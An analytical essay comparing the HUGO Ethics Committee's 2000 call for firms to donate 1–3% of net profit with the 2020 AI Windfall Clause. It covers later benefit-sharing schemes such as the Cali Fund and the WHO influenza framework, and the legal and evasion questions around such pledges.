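# The Human Genome Organisation's 2000 benefit-sharing statement as a precedent for AI windfall pledges

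## What the HUGO Ethics Committee asked of companies in 2000

In April 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international body of genetic researchers, recommended that companies give away a small part of their annual net profit, for example 1 to 3%. This was the last of six recommendations in its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000). Benefit-sharing means passing on part of the gains from research or a resource to those who contributed to it, or to people at large. Twenty years later a group of researchers proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm, made in advance, to donate part of any extremely large profits. The HUGO committee had likewise asked an industry to share large profits that it mostly had not yet made.

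### The genome race and the committee

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public collaboration among scientists from seven countries, who aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA within 15 years. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) recounts how a private rival changed the project's pace. In 1998 Craig Venter, a former government scientist, founded Celera Genomics and announced that it would finish the sequence within three years and build commercial databases from the results. The public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to put their sequences online every day, while Celera offered to release its own every three months.

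By April 2000, when geneticists met in Vancouver for the Human Genome 2000 conference, the public project had decoded more than 80% of the genome. Celera had applied for 300 patents, according to a news report in CMAJ (2000), the Canadian Medical Association's journal. The company had obtained about half its data from public sources and charged for access. Gert-Jan van Ommen, a past president of HUGO, wanted patent offices to rescind some 20,000 patents whose holders had not shown what the genes did.

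The committee said it took up benefit-sharing because private industry now spent more on genetic research than governments did. *The emergence of commercial genomics* (2013) cites a survey for the World Health Organization, which found that by 2000 firms were spending almost twice as much on genomics as public and nonprofit funders. Firms had spent very little at the start of the 1990s.

HUGO had no power over any of these firms. It was founded in 1989, according to CMAJ, to coordinate research across countries. In 2000 its ethics committee had thirteen members, including physicians, philosophers and a judge, and was chaired by the Montreal bioethicist Bartha Maria Knoppers. The committee worked by consensus, and its recommendations carried no sanctions, according to *HUGO Ethics Committee* (Chadwick 2005), written by Knoppers's successor. Knoppers told reporters in Vancouver that HUGO lacked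 legal force and that the statement was meant to "get people talking".

HUGO had already raised the idea of a percentage in its *Statement On The Principled Conduct Of Genetics Research* (1996). In that statement, the committee's predecessor called for a ban on compensation large enough to lure people into research, but exempted arrangements such as local training, health care and "the possible use of a percentage of any royalties for humanitarian purposes". Royalties are payments for the use of a patent or other property, so the clause concerned the income from a particular invention, and it only permitted the arrangement. Four years later, the committee recommended that companies pay a percentage of their overall profits.

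### From a shared genome to six recommendations

The HUGO Ethics Committee reasoned that because all humans have in essence the same genome, the genome is, at the collective level, the common heritage of humanity. The phrase comes from international law on places such as the deep seabed and outer space, which no state may own and which should benefit everyone. The committee concluded that all humans share an interest in their genetic heritage and that the Human Genome Project should therefore benefit everybody.

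It then distinguished three meanings of justice:

- Compensatory justice gives people something in return for what they contributed.
- Procedural justice requires an impartial and inclusive way of deciding who gets what.
- Distributive justice concerns fair allocation of goods and access to them, whoever contributed.

The committee thought all three relevant. It wrote that justice favours using some of the profits for health care needs, given the combination of a vast difference in power between researchers and participants, the prospect of substantial profit, and great inequality between rich and poor nations in what scientists study and who can get the results.

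The committee also appealed to solidarity. It said that members of a small group with rare genes who had helped with research would be "particularly deserving recipients of benefits", but it also wanted research to promote health universally, including in developing countries.

The committee defined a benefit as a good that contributes to the well-being of an individual or a community. It need not be money, and it depends on people's needs, values and cultural expectations, so a school or clean water could qualify. The committee said participants should not gain financially from taking part, though researchers could reimburse their time and expenses. When research on an extended family or tribe with an unusual gene ends up helping people with another disorder, the committee suggested benefits for every member of the group, including those who did not take part, because rewarding only the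 participants could divide the group.

The recommendations run as follows:

1. All of humanity should share in the benefits of genetic research and have access to them.
2. The benefits should reach beyond the people who took part.
3. Groups and communities should have a chance to discuss benefit-sharing beforehand.
4. Even without profits, researchers could provide immediate health benefits that answer a community's needs.
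5. Every participant should at least receive information about the general results and some sign of appreciation.
6. Profit-making entities should "dedicate a percentage (e.g., 1-3%) of their annual net profit", and it should go "to healthcare infrastructure and/or to humanitarian efforts".

The sixth recommendation gives 1 to 3% only as an example, marked "e.g.", so a firm that gave 0.5% would still have given a percentage. CMAJ soon printed the range without the "e.g." The percentage applies to profit after tax, which the body of the statement describes as "net profits (after taxes)". On the plain wording, this means the entire company's profit, so a conglomerate with one genetics laboratory would also count its earnings from everything else. The company chooses the recipient. The body of the statement lists many options, from vaccines and tests to local, national and international humanitarian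 work, but provides no fund to collect the money and no one to check that a firm has paid.

### The committee's reasons for 1 to 3%

Six months later the same thirteen people defended the idea in *Genetic Benefit Sharing* (Berg, Cantu and colleagues, 2000), an editorial in *Science*. They mentioned one example, a Canadian company called Newfound Genomics that devoted 1% of net profits to a charitable trust, and judged that 1 to 3% "seems most reasonable". They did not derive this range from an estimate of need or from what firms had gained by using the genome. Money that a firm already spent on research into diseases of developing countries would not count towards the contribution. They aimed to set a "minimal moral guideline" and a realistic benchmark, so the range is best read as a guess at what companies might accept.

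Berg and colleagues had further reasons for preferring voluntary action. A compulsory scheme has to identify who owes money and when, which is difficult in genetic research. Profits may arrive many years after the original study and go to a different firm from the one that ran it. Patents are a poor basis for collecting a share because they may expire before the product makes money, or soon after. When many genes influence a common disease, there may be thousands of contributors with no organisation to represent them. They concluded that it would be better for companies to act directly, in keeping with the values of the communities concerned.

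Because of the same difficulties, they called broad distribution, "perhaps to the health care infrastructures of entire nations", the most practical solution. They also had a moral reason. Applied research concentrated on diseases common in North America, Europe, Japan and a few other places where many people could pay for the new technology, so without some correction the gains might go only to rich people in rich nations.

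The committee said that companies involved in human health have special obligations beyond paying taxes, which is a civic duty that falls on everyone. It therefore did not accept that a company's taxes already cover its contribution to hospitals and clinics. Basing the donation on after-tax profit fits this position, since a firm pays its taxes before working out the donation.

### What the percentage would have raised

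A firm with a net profit of $1 billion would give between $10 million and $30 million. If it had earned $1.25 billion before tax and paid $250 million in tax, the gift would be between 0.8% and 2.4% of its pre-tax profit. The suggested rate does not rise with size, and small profitable firms are not exempt.

A firm that made a loss would give nothing, however much its investors had put in. Because the donation is based on annual profit, losses from earlier years do not seem to reduce it. A company that lost $400 million a year for five years and then made $1 billion in the sixth would be asked to give $10 million to $30 million for that year, despite having lost $1 billion overall.

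Biotechnology companies normally lost money. The Biotechnology Industry Organization represented more than 800 companies, which did much of the commercial genetic research, and Berg and colleagues reported that its members had together lost $5 billion in the previous year. Some members were presumably profitable and could have paid, but the group as a whole had no profit to share. The pharmaceutical industry, by contrast, had net profits of 19%, the highest of any industry in the Fortune 500 list of large American companies. If that figure is a share of sales, as such figures usually are, the suggested donation amounts to roughly 0.2 to 0.6% of sales.

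So in 2000 nearly all the money would have come from drug makers, whose profits presumably owed little to the new genetics, and hardly any from genomics companies. The committee knew this and expected it to change as drug companies, in alliance with biotechnology firms, brought gene-based medicines to market. For the genomics companies, the requested percentage applied mainly to future profits.

### Does a shared genome create a debt?

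The common heritage argument is a weak step among the several needed to get from a fact about human biology to a payment by a company. Schroeder and Pogge (2009), in *Justice and the Convention on Biological Diversity*, describe two conflicting interpretations of common heritage. Under one, people may use a common resource only on terms that benefit all, and the HUGO statement is their example of this view. Under the other, whoever reaches a common resource first may take it. For centuries, botanists from rich countries took plants from poor ones on roughly the second understanding and shared nothing. Developing countries remembered this when UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, drafted its 1997 declaration on the genome. Kabata and Thaldar report that these countries feared the words "common heritage" would let international companies appropriate the genome, and that government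 experts settled on heritage "in a symbolic sense".

The analogy to the seabed has a further problem. A mining company that removes ore leaves less for others, but a laboratory that reads the public genome sequence uses nothing up. Kabata and Thaldar point out that the sequence is a reference map and that any health benefit has to come from further research. A company could reasonably say that everyone already has the sequence for free, and that it paid for the research.

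Berg and colleagues also argued from solidarity that people owe each other a share in goods such as health because they share 99.9% of their genetic makeup. If so, the obligation falls on a bank's shareholders as much as on a drug company's, and the natural way to meet an obligation that everyone has is a tax. The committee's answer was that health companies have a special obligation, but it never gave a separate argument for this. In April it wrote that such companies "may have" special moral obligations, and by October it had dropped the "may".

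The committee's best reason for singling out these companies is that an organisation that takes samples from much less powerful people, and stands to profit from the samples, risks exploiting those people. That reason does identify particular firms, but it seems to call for paying the people who gave the samples, and the committee wanted the money to reach many others too.

Schroeder (2019), in *Benefit Sharing*, distinguishes fairness in exchange from distributive fairness. Fairness in exchange requires that whoever contributes samples or knowledge get a fair return. Distributive fairness concerns how a society or the world divides its goods, whether or not the recipients took part. Schroeder classes the HUGO statement under distributive fairness because the committee refused to limit benefits to contributors. An often-cited definition by Schroeder, which appears in *Is benefit sharing with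 research participants lawful in South Africa?*, limits benefit-sharing in human genetics to giving part of the gains "to the resource providers to achieve justice in exchange". By that definition, most of what the sixth recommendation asks for would hardly count as benefit-sharing.

Distributive fairness is usually a matter between a state and its citizens. It explains who should receive benefits much better than why a private firm should pay for them. The committee in effect used fairness in exchange to decide who should pay and distributive fairness to decide who should receive. In *Benefit Sharing*, a chapter on health research, Simm finds the same tension among the statement's justifications: compensation favours those directly involved and can leave out the rest of their community, while an appeal to shared human heritage tends to overlook the particular communities where the research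 happens.

The combination is easier to defend for common diseases. If a heart drug draws on samples from tens of thousands of people, each contribution is tiny and tracing the donors is expensive, so a gift to the health system that serves them is a fair substitute for paying each donor. The combination is harder to defend when the samples come from a single family with a rare gene, because the donors and the profiting company are easy to identify. The committee allowed for that case by asking for recognition of the original group.

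The committee also mentioned in passing that companies would eventually commercialise much of the research that governments and nonprofits had paid for. Celera's use of public data was an obvious example. The committee might have made more of this argument, because it explains why a genomics company should pay when a bank need not. The genomics company owes a specific debt to the taxpayers who funded the research it uses. But most of those taxpayers lived in the rich countries that the committee worried would keep the benefits for themselves.

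The wording of the recommendation also did little to prevent that outcome. Companies could choose whether to give locally or abroad, so one in Boston could give its 1% to a hospital there and comply in full. Schroeder regards the distributive approach as idealistic and doubts that it gives practical guidance. The percentage did, however, give companies a rough idea of how much to donate.

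## What became of the percentage in genomics, 2000 to 2026

Newfound Genomics, the only company the HUGO committee cited as an example, had promised 1% of its net profits to a charitable trust. It worked in Newfoundland, where most people of European descent trace their ancestry to a small group of settlers from Ireland and England. Geneticists value such populations because people with the same disorder are more likely to share the same genetic cause, which makes that cause easier to find.

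Newfoundlanders had recent reason to ask what they got in return for taking part in genetic research. *How to Best Implement Shared Benefits From Human Genetic Research* (Skeard, 2026) describes how researchers from a Texas medical college came to Grand Falls-Windsor in the late 1990s, drew blood, wrote down family histories and left. People called them the "Texas Vampires", and relatives never learned whether they carried a gene for a deadly heart condition.

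A 1% pledge from a young company was worth little in the short run. The trust would have received $20,000 on a profit of $2 million. A web search for Newfound Genomics brings up no record of a profit, a payment to the trust, or what became of the business.

A search for the HUGO percentage in PubMed, the main index of medical research, also found no company that adopted or paid it. Two searches cannot rule out that one did, because a company could have given 1% to a hospital without mentioning HUGO, and nobody was keeping a register. But if a large drug company had publicly committed to the figure, people writing about benefit-sharing would probably have cited it.

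In Newfoundland, the Texas affair led to a provincial research ethics board and a 2003 policy report on commercial genetic research. According to Skeard, most of the report's recommendations remain unimplemented, and there is still no formal requirement to benefit populations that contribute to genetic research. Little of the expected industry arrived. In the early 2000s the town of Gander ran advertisements inviting biotechnology researchers to use its residents' data, but no notable project followed.

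### How people received the figure

In their 2013 review of HUGO's ethics work, *The Human Genome Organisation: towards next-generation ethics*, Bartha Maria Knoppers, Adrian Thorogood and Ruth Chadwick wrote that the concrete figure had drawn attention from the press and policymakers. Knoppers and Chadwick had both led the committee, so they were partly judging their own work.

Chadwick had already written in 2005 that the statement was arguably best known for the percentage. Even Chadwick, who chaired the committee, left out the "e.g." and the option of paying for healthcare infrastructure, and summarised the statement as having companies give "between 1 and 3%" to humanitarian endeavours. Chadwick thought such statements were valuable mainly for the thinking behind them and the debate they started, and called this one very influential in that respect. That is a fair defence of an ethics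 committee, but the statement could meet that standard without any company paying.

Scholars made more use of the committee's definitions. *A scoping review of considerations and practices for benefit sharing in biobanking* covered 29 articles about collections of human samples. Only three defined "benefit", and all three used the HUGO definition. For "benefit sharing", seven articles adopted Schroeder's narrower definition, while two listed elements of the HUGO statement. So the more popular view in this literature was that a company owes something to contributors but nothing in particular to humanity.

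Companies had a chance to respond in 2001 and 2002, when the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a coalition of 160 international companies, organised a dialogue on patents and medical biotechnology. About 50 people, including representatives of drug companies and campaign groups, met in Montreux and London and otherwise corresponded online. The dialogue's Berlin moderators, van den Daele, Döbert and Seiler, reported a basic disagreement over consent in *Access to human genetic resources* (2003). Industry participants tended to say that research subjects should decide for themselves whether to demand a share of the benefits. The other participants put more weight on inequality and wanted rules to stop people with little power from signing too much away.

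The industry position is hard to reconcile with a flat percentage for humanity. If a company owes only what its research subjects negotiated, it owes nothing to subjects who asked for nothing or to people who never gave a sample. The HUGO committee wanted companies to pay for the benefit of both groups.

At least one genomics company later made a larger pledge, based on revenue and equity instead of profit. Variant Bio promises on its website to share 4% of its revenue and 4% of its equity value, in the long term, with the communities that gave it their DNA and health information. If a company's profit is a fifth of its revenue, 4% of revenue is 20% of profit, almost seven times the top of the HUGO range.

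The pledge can also pay out when the company loses money, as most genomics companies do. If Variant Bio took in $10 million in a year and lost $40 million, the revenue share would be $400,000, while a percentage of profit would be nothing. The equity share could matter even more, because biotechnology investors often make their money by selling a company that has never made a profit. Four percent of a company worth $500 million is $20 million. However, Variant Bio's money is for its partner communities in return for their contribution, so the pledge is closer to Schroeder's definition than to HUGO's.

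### Bargaining over access

For plants, animals and microbes, governments took a different approach in the Nagoya Protocol, which they adopted in 2010 as an addition to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. A company that wants biological material from a country that regulates access needs the government's consent, and the two sides must agree terms, which can include fees or royalties. The protocol sets no common percentage, and a government can refuse an offer it dislikes. The protocol excludes human genetic material, so it did not help the people whose samples had concerned the HUGO committee.

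The World Health Organization's 2011 influenza framework grew out of Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. Vaccine makers rely on a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses from around the world and prepares strains for vaccines. Indonesia objected that companies would turn its samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

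The framework that governments then negotiated ties access to the viruses to the sharing of benefits. Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network together pay WHO about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. A manufacturer that receives potential pandemic viruses from the network also signs a contract with WHO, in which it chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating part of its vaccine production in a pandemic.

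### The Cali Fund

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a country can control who takes a plant, but once a laboratory has put the plant's genetic sequence in a public database, a company can use the sequence without an agreement with that country. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) points out that this gap weakens the whole arrangement. In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity responded with the Cali Fund, which collects money from companies that use such data. At least half is meant to support indigenous peoples and local communities, and most of the rest is for conservation and research in developing countries.

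The founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), lists industries that may benefit from the data, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and related information services such as artificial intelligence. Public databases and universities do not have to pay, and a company in one of these industries does not have to pay if it does not use the data, even indirectly.

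A user company should contribute if its averages over the preceding three years exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The HUGO committee made no such exemption for small firms. A biotechnology company with $200 million in the bank, $10 million in sales and no profit exceeds only the first threshold, so it is not expected to contribute. If its average sales grow to $60 million, it exceeds two and should contribute, even if it still makes no profit.

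The indicative rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. The profit rate is the bottom of the HUGO range, though the decision does not say whether it means profit before or after tax. The two rates give the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, they work out as follows:

| Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
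| $400 million | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $40 million | $400,000 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| None (a loss) | $0 | $2 million | $0 |

A revenue rate therefore keeps money coming in when profits are low. It is also harder to avoid. If the company in the first row pays $350 million in royalties to a sister company in a low-tax country, its own profit falls to $50 million. 1% of that profit is $500,000, while 0.1% of its revenue is still $2 million. Calculating profit for the whole corporate group would capture the shifted profit, but someone would have to obtain and check the group's accounts.

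These advantages disappear if the company may choose which rate to use, and the decision does not specify who chooses. Makowska-Curran's estimates use a "minimum rule", under which a company pays the lower amount. Most eligible drug companies would then pay on revenue, because that option gives very profitable companies a discount. Unprofitable companies would still pay nothing. To protect the fund against low or shifted profits, governments would have to ask for the higher amount, or for payments based only on revenue.

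A reasonable objection to doing so is that $2 million is 5% of the company's profit in the third row, and that a firm making a loss would have to pay out of its capital. Like the HUGO percentage, both rates also apply to the whole company, even if little of its business depends on genetic data.

### What the fund has collected

Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* that the UN had hoped the fund would raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Makowska-Curran estimated from the accounts of 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries that the rates would raise $3.6 billion a year if every company paid. With realistic voluntary uptake, the estimate fell to about $0.9 billion, nearly half of it from drug companies. These estimates exclude companies based in the United States because it is not a party to the convention.

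By the end of 2025, ten months after the fund opened, one contributor had paid in $1,000, according to the MPTF Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British companies Prozomix and TierraViva AI had given $5,000 and $1,000, and Belgium's E-BIOM had given $1,085. Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

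That is less than 0.001% of the lower estimate for a single year. Makowska-Curran warns that voluntary schemes usually start slowly and pick up as more firms join, so the estimate overstates what to expect in the early years. Even so, none of the large companies that were supposed to provide most of the money is on the list.

The three companies that paid were probably not the intended payers. A company exactly at the thresholds for sales and profit would owe $50,000 under either rate, ten times the largest payment. So the three were either small firms that gave without being asked or larger ones that gave far less than the rate.

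The fund was also supposed to cover its own running costs. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that the fund's secretariat did not get started in 2025 for lack of resources, and that staff lent part-time by the convention did the work.

The decision uses the word "should" and only invites governments to encourage companies to pay. A policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had or was discussing a law to do this. Even the word "should" annoyed some in the industry. *Multilateral benefit sharing mechanism for digital sequence information*, an article in the trade publication pharmaphorum, criticised the wording for not making clear that payment was voluntary.

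The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, which represents the drug industry at the UN, called the rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic". According to Sherrington and Healy, it proposed that each company choose its own level. It also wanted a guarantee that companies that contributed would not have to pay for the same data under other laws. The industry's main federation thus rejected 1%, even with a cheaper option for its most profitable members, a quarter of a century after the HUGO committee had judged 1 to 3% realistic.

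The federation objected to the fund's design as well as the amount. It told AFP that the low participation reflected questions about the design, which in its view overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money. These are fair questions, but a firm that wanted to support the fund could have made a first payment of more than a few thousand dollars while it waited for answers.

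The parties were due to settle the thresholds and rates when they met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2026), instead reaffirmed the indicative rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference. It also called for a study of other ways to calculate payments, such as from particular products and services, which could address the complaint about charging the whole company. Under the draft, the fund could make early payouts only if it reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had received.

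### Why influenza companies pay

Vaccine makers regularly need new virus strains, which they get from the WHO network. A company that refused to contribute would put at risk an arrangement that its own products depend on. WHO also knows which companies use the network, so it can bill a company and its competitors alike. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, said the lack of this feature was a main difficulty for the Cali Fund, since a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not.

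A company that pays nothing into the Cali Fund keeps the same access to public sequence data as one that pays in full. The fund can offer only a certificate stating that the company has met all expectations for sharing money from the data that year. The certificate is useful to a company that a government would otherwise charge separately. Makowska-Curran notes that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their national laws to sequence data from their territory, but enforcement is limited, and companies are not yet sure that governments would accept the certificate. If more countries charged for the data and waived the charge for certificate holders, companies would have a much stronger reason to pay into the fund.

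The HUGO committee was in an even weaker position, because it had no certificate to offer and no control over the human genome sequence. In 2002 it went further and declared databases of human genomes to be global public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Chadwick saw this as a way to secure fair access to the benefits of the research. That is a good reason, since free data helps scientists in poor countries as well as rich companies. But free access also gives up the leverage that WHO uses to get companies to pay.

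Using that kind of power also has drawbacks. Indonesia got its way partly by withholding samples that other countries needed to track a dangerous virus. The influenza industry's resulting payments to WHO are also small, and they do not rise with profits. A single drug company with a net profit of $2.8 billion would owe as much under the HUGO committee's 1% as the whole industry pays in a year. But WHO has collected money from the industry every year since 2012.

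## The Windfall Clause of 2020 compared with the HUGO percentage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. He argued that people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity, and offered the clause as a way for a firm to respect that principle and still make money. The firm would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", and all profits above that would go to humanity as a whole.

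Bostrom's trillion-dollar threshold was only an example, as was the HUGO committee's 1 to 3%. Every profitable firm gives a small share of its profits under the HUGO rule, whereas almost no firm ever gives anything under Bostrom's, but one that earns $5 trillion gives away $4 trillion.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn considered more generally what policy would have to achieve if superintelligence arrived. Dafoe and Flynn then joined Cullen O'Keefe and three others at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI to turn the clause into a detailed proposal. They wrote a short paper (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and a full report (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), both titled *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI, which employed O'Keefe, was one of the funders. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the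 Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, the interviewer Lucas Perry describes the proposal as an attempt to serve Bostrom's principle.

The 2020 Windfall Clause avoids two weaknesses of a trillion-dollar ceiling. A fixed sum becomes a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows. $1 trillion was about 1.2% of gross world product (GWP) in 2018, but would be less than 0.4% of the $268 trillion economy that the OECD projects for 2060. And a firm that keeps nothing above the ceiling has no reason to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore measure profits against GWP and let the firm keep at least half of every extra dollar.

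### How the formula works

The formula is only an illustration, and its rates are marginal, as with income tax. A signatory firm would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

The 1% bracket is mostly for practice. It gets the firm used to paying and the recipients used to handling the money while the sums are small, and it makes it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. The rate is modest, since a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. Such a company could reach the bottom of the HUGO range by redirecting its existing donations to health care.

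O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of the firm's profit. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. Divided equally among 10 billion people, it comes to about $49 each.

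### The same firms under both rules

The HUGO percentage applies to profit after tax and the Clause to profit before tax. Ignoring that difference, the two rules give these results:

| Firm | Profit | Share of GWP | Owed under the Clause | Owed under HUGO (1–3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2018 | $59.5 billion | 0.07% | $0 | $0.6–1.8 billion |
| Saudi Aramco, 2018 | $111 billion | 0.13% | $0.25 billion | $1.1–3.3 billion |
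| A firm at exactly 1% of 2018 GWP | $858 billion | 1% | $7.7 billion | $8.6–25.7 billion |
| The example for 2060 | $5 trillion | 1.87% | $488 billion | $50–150 billion |

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose 2018 profits would have put it above the zero bracket. Apple, which had the second-highest profits, would have owed nothing.

The Clause becomes more demanding than the HUGO percentage only at around the point where a windfall begins. If a firm's profits are *p* percent of GWP, and *p* is between 1 and 10, it owes 0.009 + 0.2(*p* − 1) percent of GWP. This equals 1% of its profits when *p* is about 1.01, and 3% when *p* is about 1.12. In the 2018 economy, those profits would have been about $862 billion and $964 billion. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the Clause, even the most profitable company is still several hundred billion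 dollars short of 1% of world GDP.

The amount raised also depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Suppose that AI companies together made $8 trillion in profit in an economy the size of 2018's. A single firm making all of it would owe about $1.4 trillion under the Clause. Twenty firms making $400 billion each would owe about $63 billion in total, less than the $80 billion they would give at HUGO's lowest rate. The Clause therefore addresses extreme concentration of profits, and would do little to share the gains from an AI boom in which many companies prospered, however large the boom.

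The other terms differ as follows:

| | HUGO statement | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Annual net profit, after tax | Annual profit before income tax, including subsidiaries |
| Threshold | Any profit | 0.1% of GWP, with large payments only above 1% |
| Rate | A flat percentage, e.g. 1–3% | 0%, 1%, 20% and 50% by bracket |
| Legal force | None | A binding contract, once a firm has signed |
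| Recipient | Health care infrastructure or humanitarian efforts, as the company chooses | A separate distributor, for the benefit of humanity |

The distributor matters because it gives someone the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three forms it could take: a fund in which experts make grants, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that apply AI to the UN's development goals. They leave open which form to use and whether poorer countries should get more.

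### Precedents for the Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues devote a chapter to precedents. In the 1960s and 1970s, an informal "5 percent club" of leading American firms gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. Before its 2004 stock market listing, Google announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. OpenAI had recently capped its investors' returns. In 1946 Union Minière, a company in the Belgian Congo that had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

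Neither the chapter nor any of the report's 385 endnotes mentions HUGO, and a web search found no one who has linked the HUGO percentage to the Clause. Nothing in the report suggests that the 2020 proposal drew on HUGO, but Bostrom could still have had it in mind in 2014.

The HUGO case would have been a useful addition, because in all of these corporate examples the company chose to give. Firms in the 5 percent club set their own figure, and it was higher than the top of the HUGO range. In genomics, an outside committee asked an entire industry for money, and no company is known to have paid. The proposal for the Clause also came mostly from outside the companies that would have to sign it.

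### Why directors could lawfully sign

A large share of major American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Courts there usually defer to directors' judgment about donations, since goodwill can benefit a business, but they require a gift to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on the point, a company had agreed to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of net income and the other at 15 to 17%, and the court approved it without deciding which figure was right.

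A donation of 1 to 3% of net profit falls well within that guide, so directors could have followed HUGO without any special legal argument. Payments under the Clause pass 10% of profits once a firm earns more than about 1.9% of GWP, and they approach 50% at the extreme. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and they compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive options that later yielded more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable pay when the company granted them, even though the sum looks absurd in hindsight.

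To estimate the expected cost, they imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060. If it succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year for ever. They discount future payments at 10% a year, which they treat as multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The value in 2019 of all the payments from 2060 onwards is then

$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = $64.9 billion,

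and a 1% chance of having to pay that is worth $649 million. (The more usual method of dividing by 1.1 for each year gives about $1.08 billion.) Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. So the promise would cost about as much as a generous year of corporate philanthropy, with the difference that it covers all future years.

The result depends almost entirely on the windfall being unlikely and far away. As an illustration, and not a forecast, take a firm in 2026 with a 10% chance of owing the same annual sum from 2035. The calculation becomes

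$488.12 billion × 0.9⁹ ÷ 0.1 × 10% = about $189 billion,

or 291 times the original estimate. The higher probability multiplies the cost by 10 and the shorter wait multiplies it by 29. The true figure would probably be higher still, because the world economy will be smaller in 2035 than in 2060, and a $5 trillion profit would therefore be a larger share of it.

No board could describe $189 billion as a normal charitable gift. It would have to show that signing brought benefits on the same scale, such as easier recruitment or a lower risk of nationalisation. Alternatively, it could argue from proportion, because the firm's expected windfall has grown by the same factor and the promise still costs 9.8% of it, just inside the Delaware guide. That argument no longer depends on the windfall being improbable, but it works only for profits below about 1.9% of GWP.

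O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent", and that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They treat a firm's willingness to sign as evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. The best time to secure signatures is therefore before anyone knows which firms will earn a windfall, because afterwards the firms whose promises would be worth most have the strongest reasons to refuse.

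A firm that signs early would find it hard to get out of the contract through the courts. Shareholders normally have three years from the signing to challenge it, and Delaware judges are reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor.

### Why not a tax?

A government could tax windfall profits instead, with a democratic mandate and much better means of collection. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this might be preferable, and the Clause would not prevent it. They suggest that a broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause, with an independent body to judge whether a given tax qualifies.

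*The Windfall Clause* argues for a private promise in addition to taxes mainly because governments spend most tax revenue at home. Foreign aid made up 1.2% of the American budget in 2016, so a country that taxed an AI giant would probably spend nearly all the money on its own citizens. This is a strong point, and it applies equally to the HUGO committee's hope of helping poor countries. The paper's other reason, that a few firms are easier to persuade than a political majority, is less convincing after the experience with genomics companies.

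### Evasion and weak remedies

With trillions of dollars at stake, a firm would look for ways around its promise. It might move profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends first, or sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries together. A company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, including a binding debt to the distributor, so it could not avoid the obligation by paying dividends first. The proceeds of a sale would count as profit, so a firm that sold its AI for what it was worth would owe at least as much as before.

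That last reply is weaker if the firm sells early. If a firm with no other profits, in a world economy the size of 2018's, sold a promising system for $80 billion before anyone could tell what the system would earn, the price would be below 0.1% of gross world product. The seller would owe nothing, and the buyer would keep the whole windfall.

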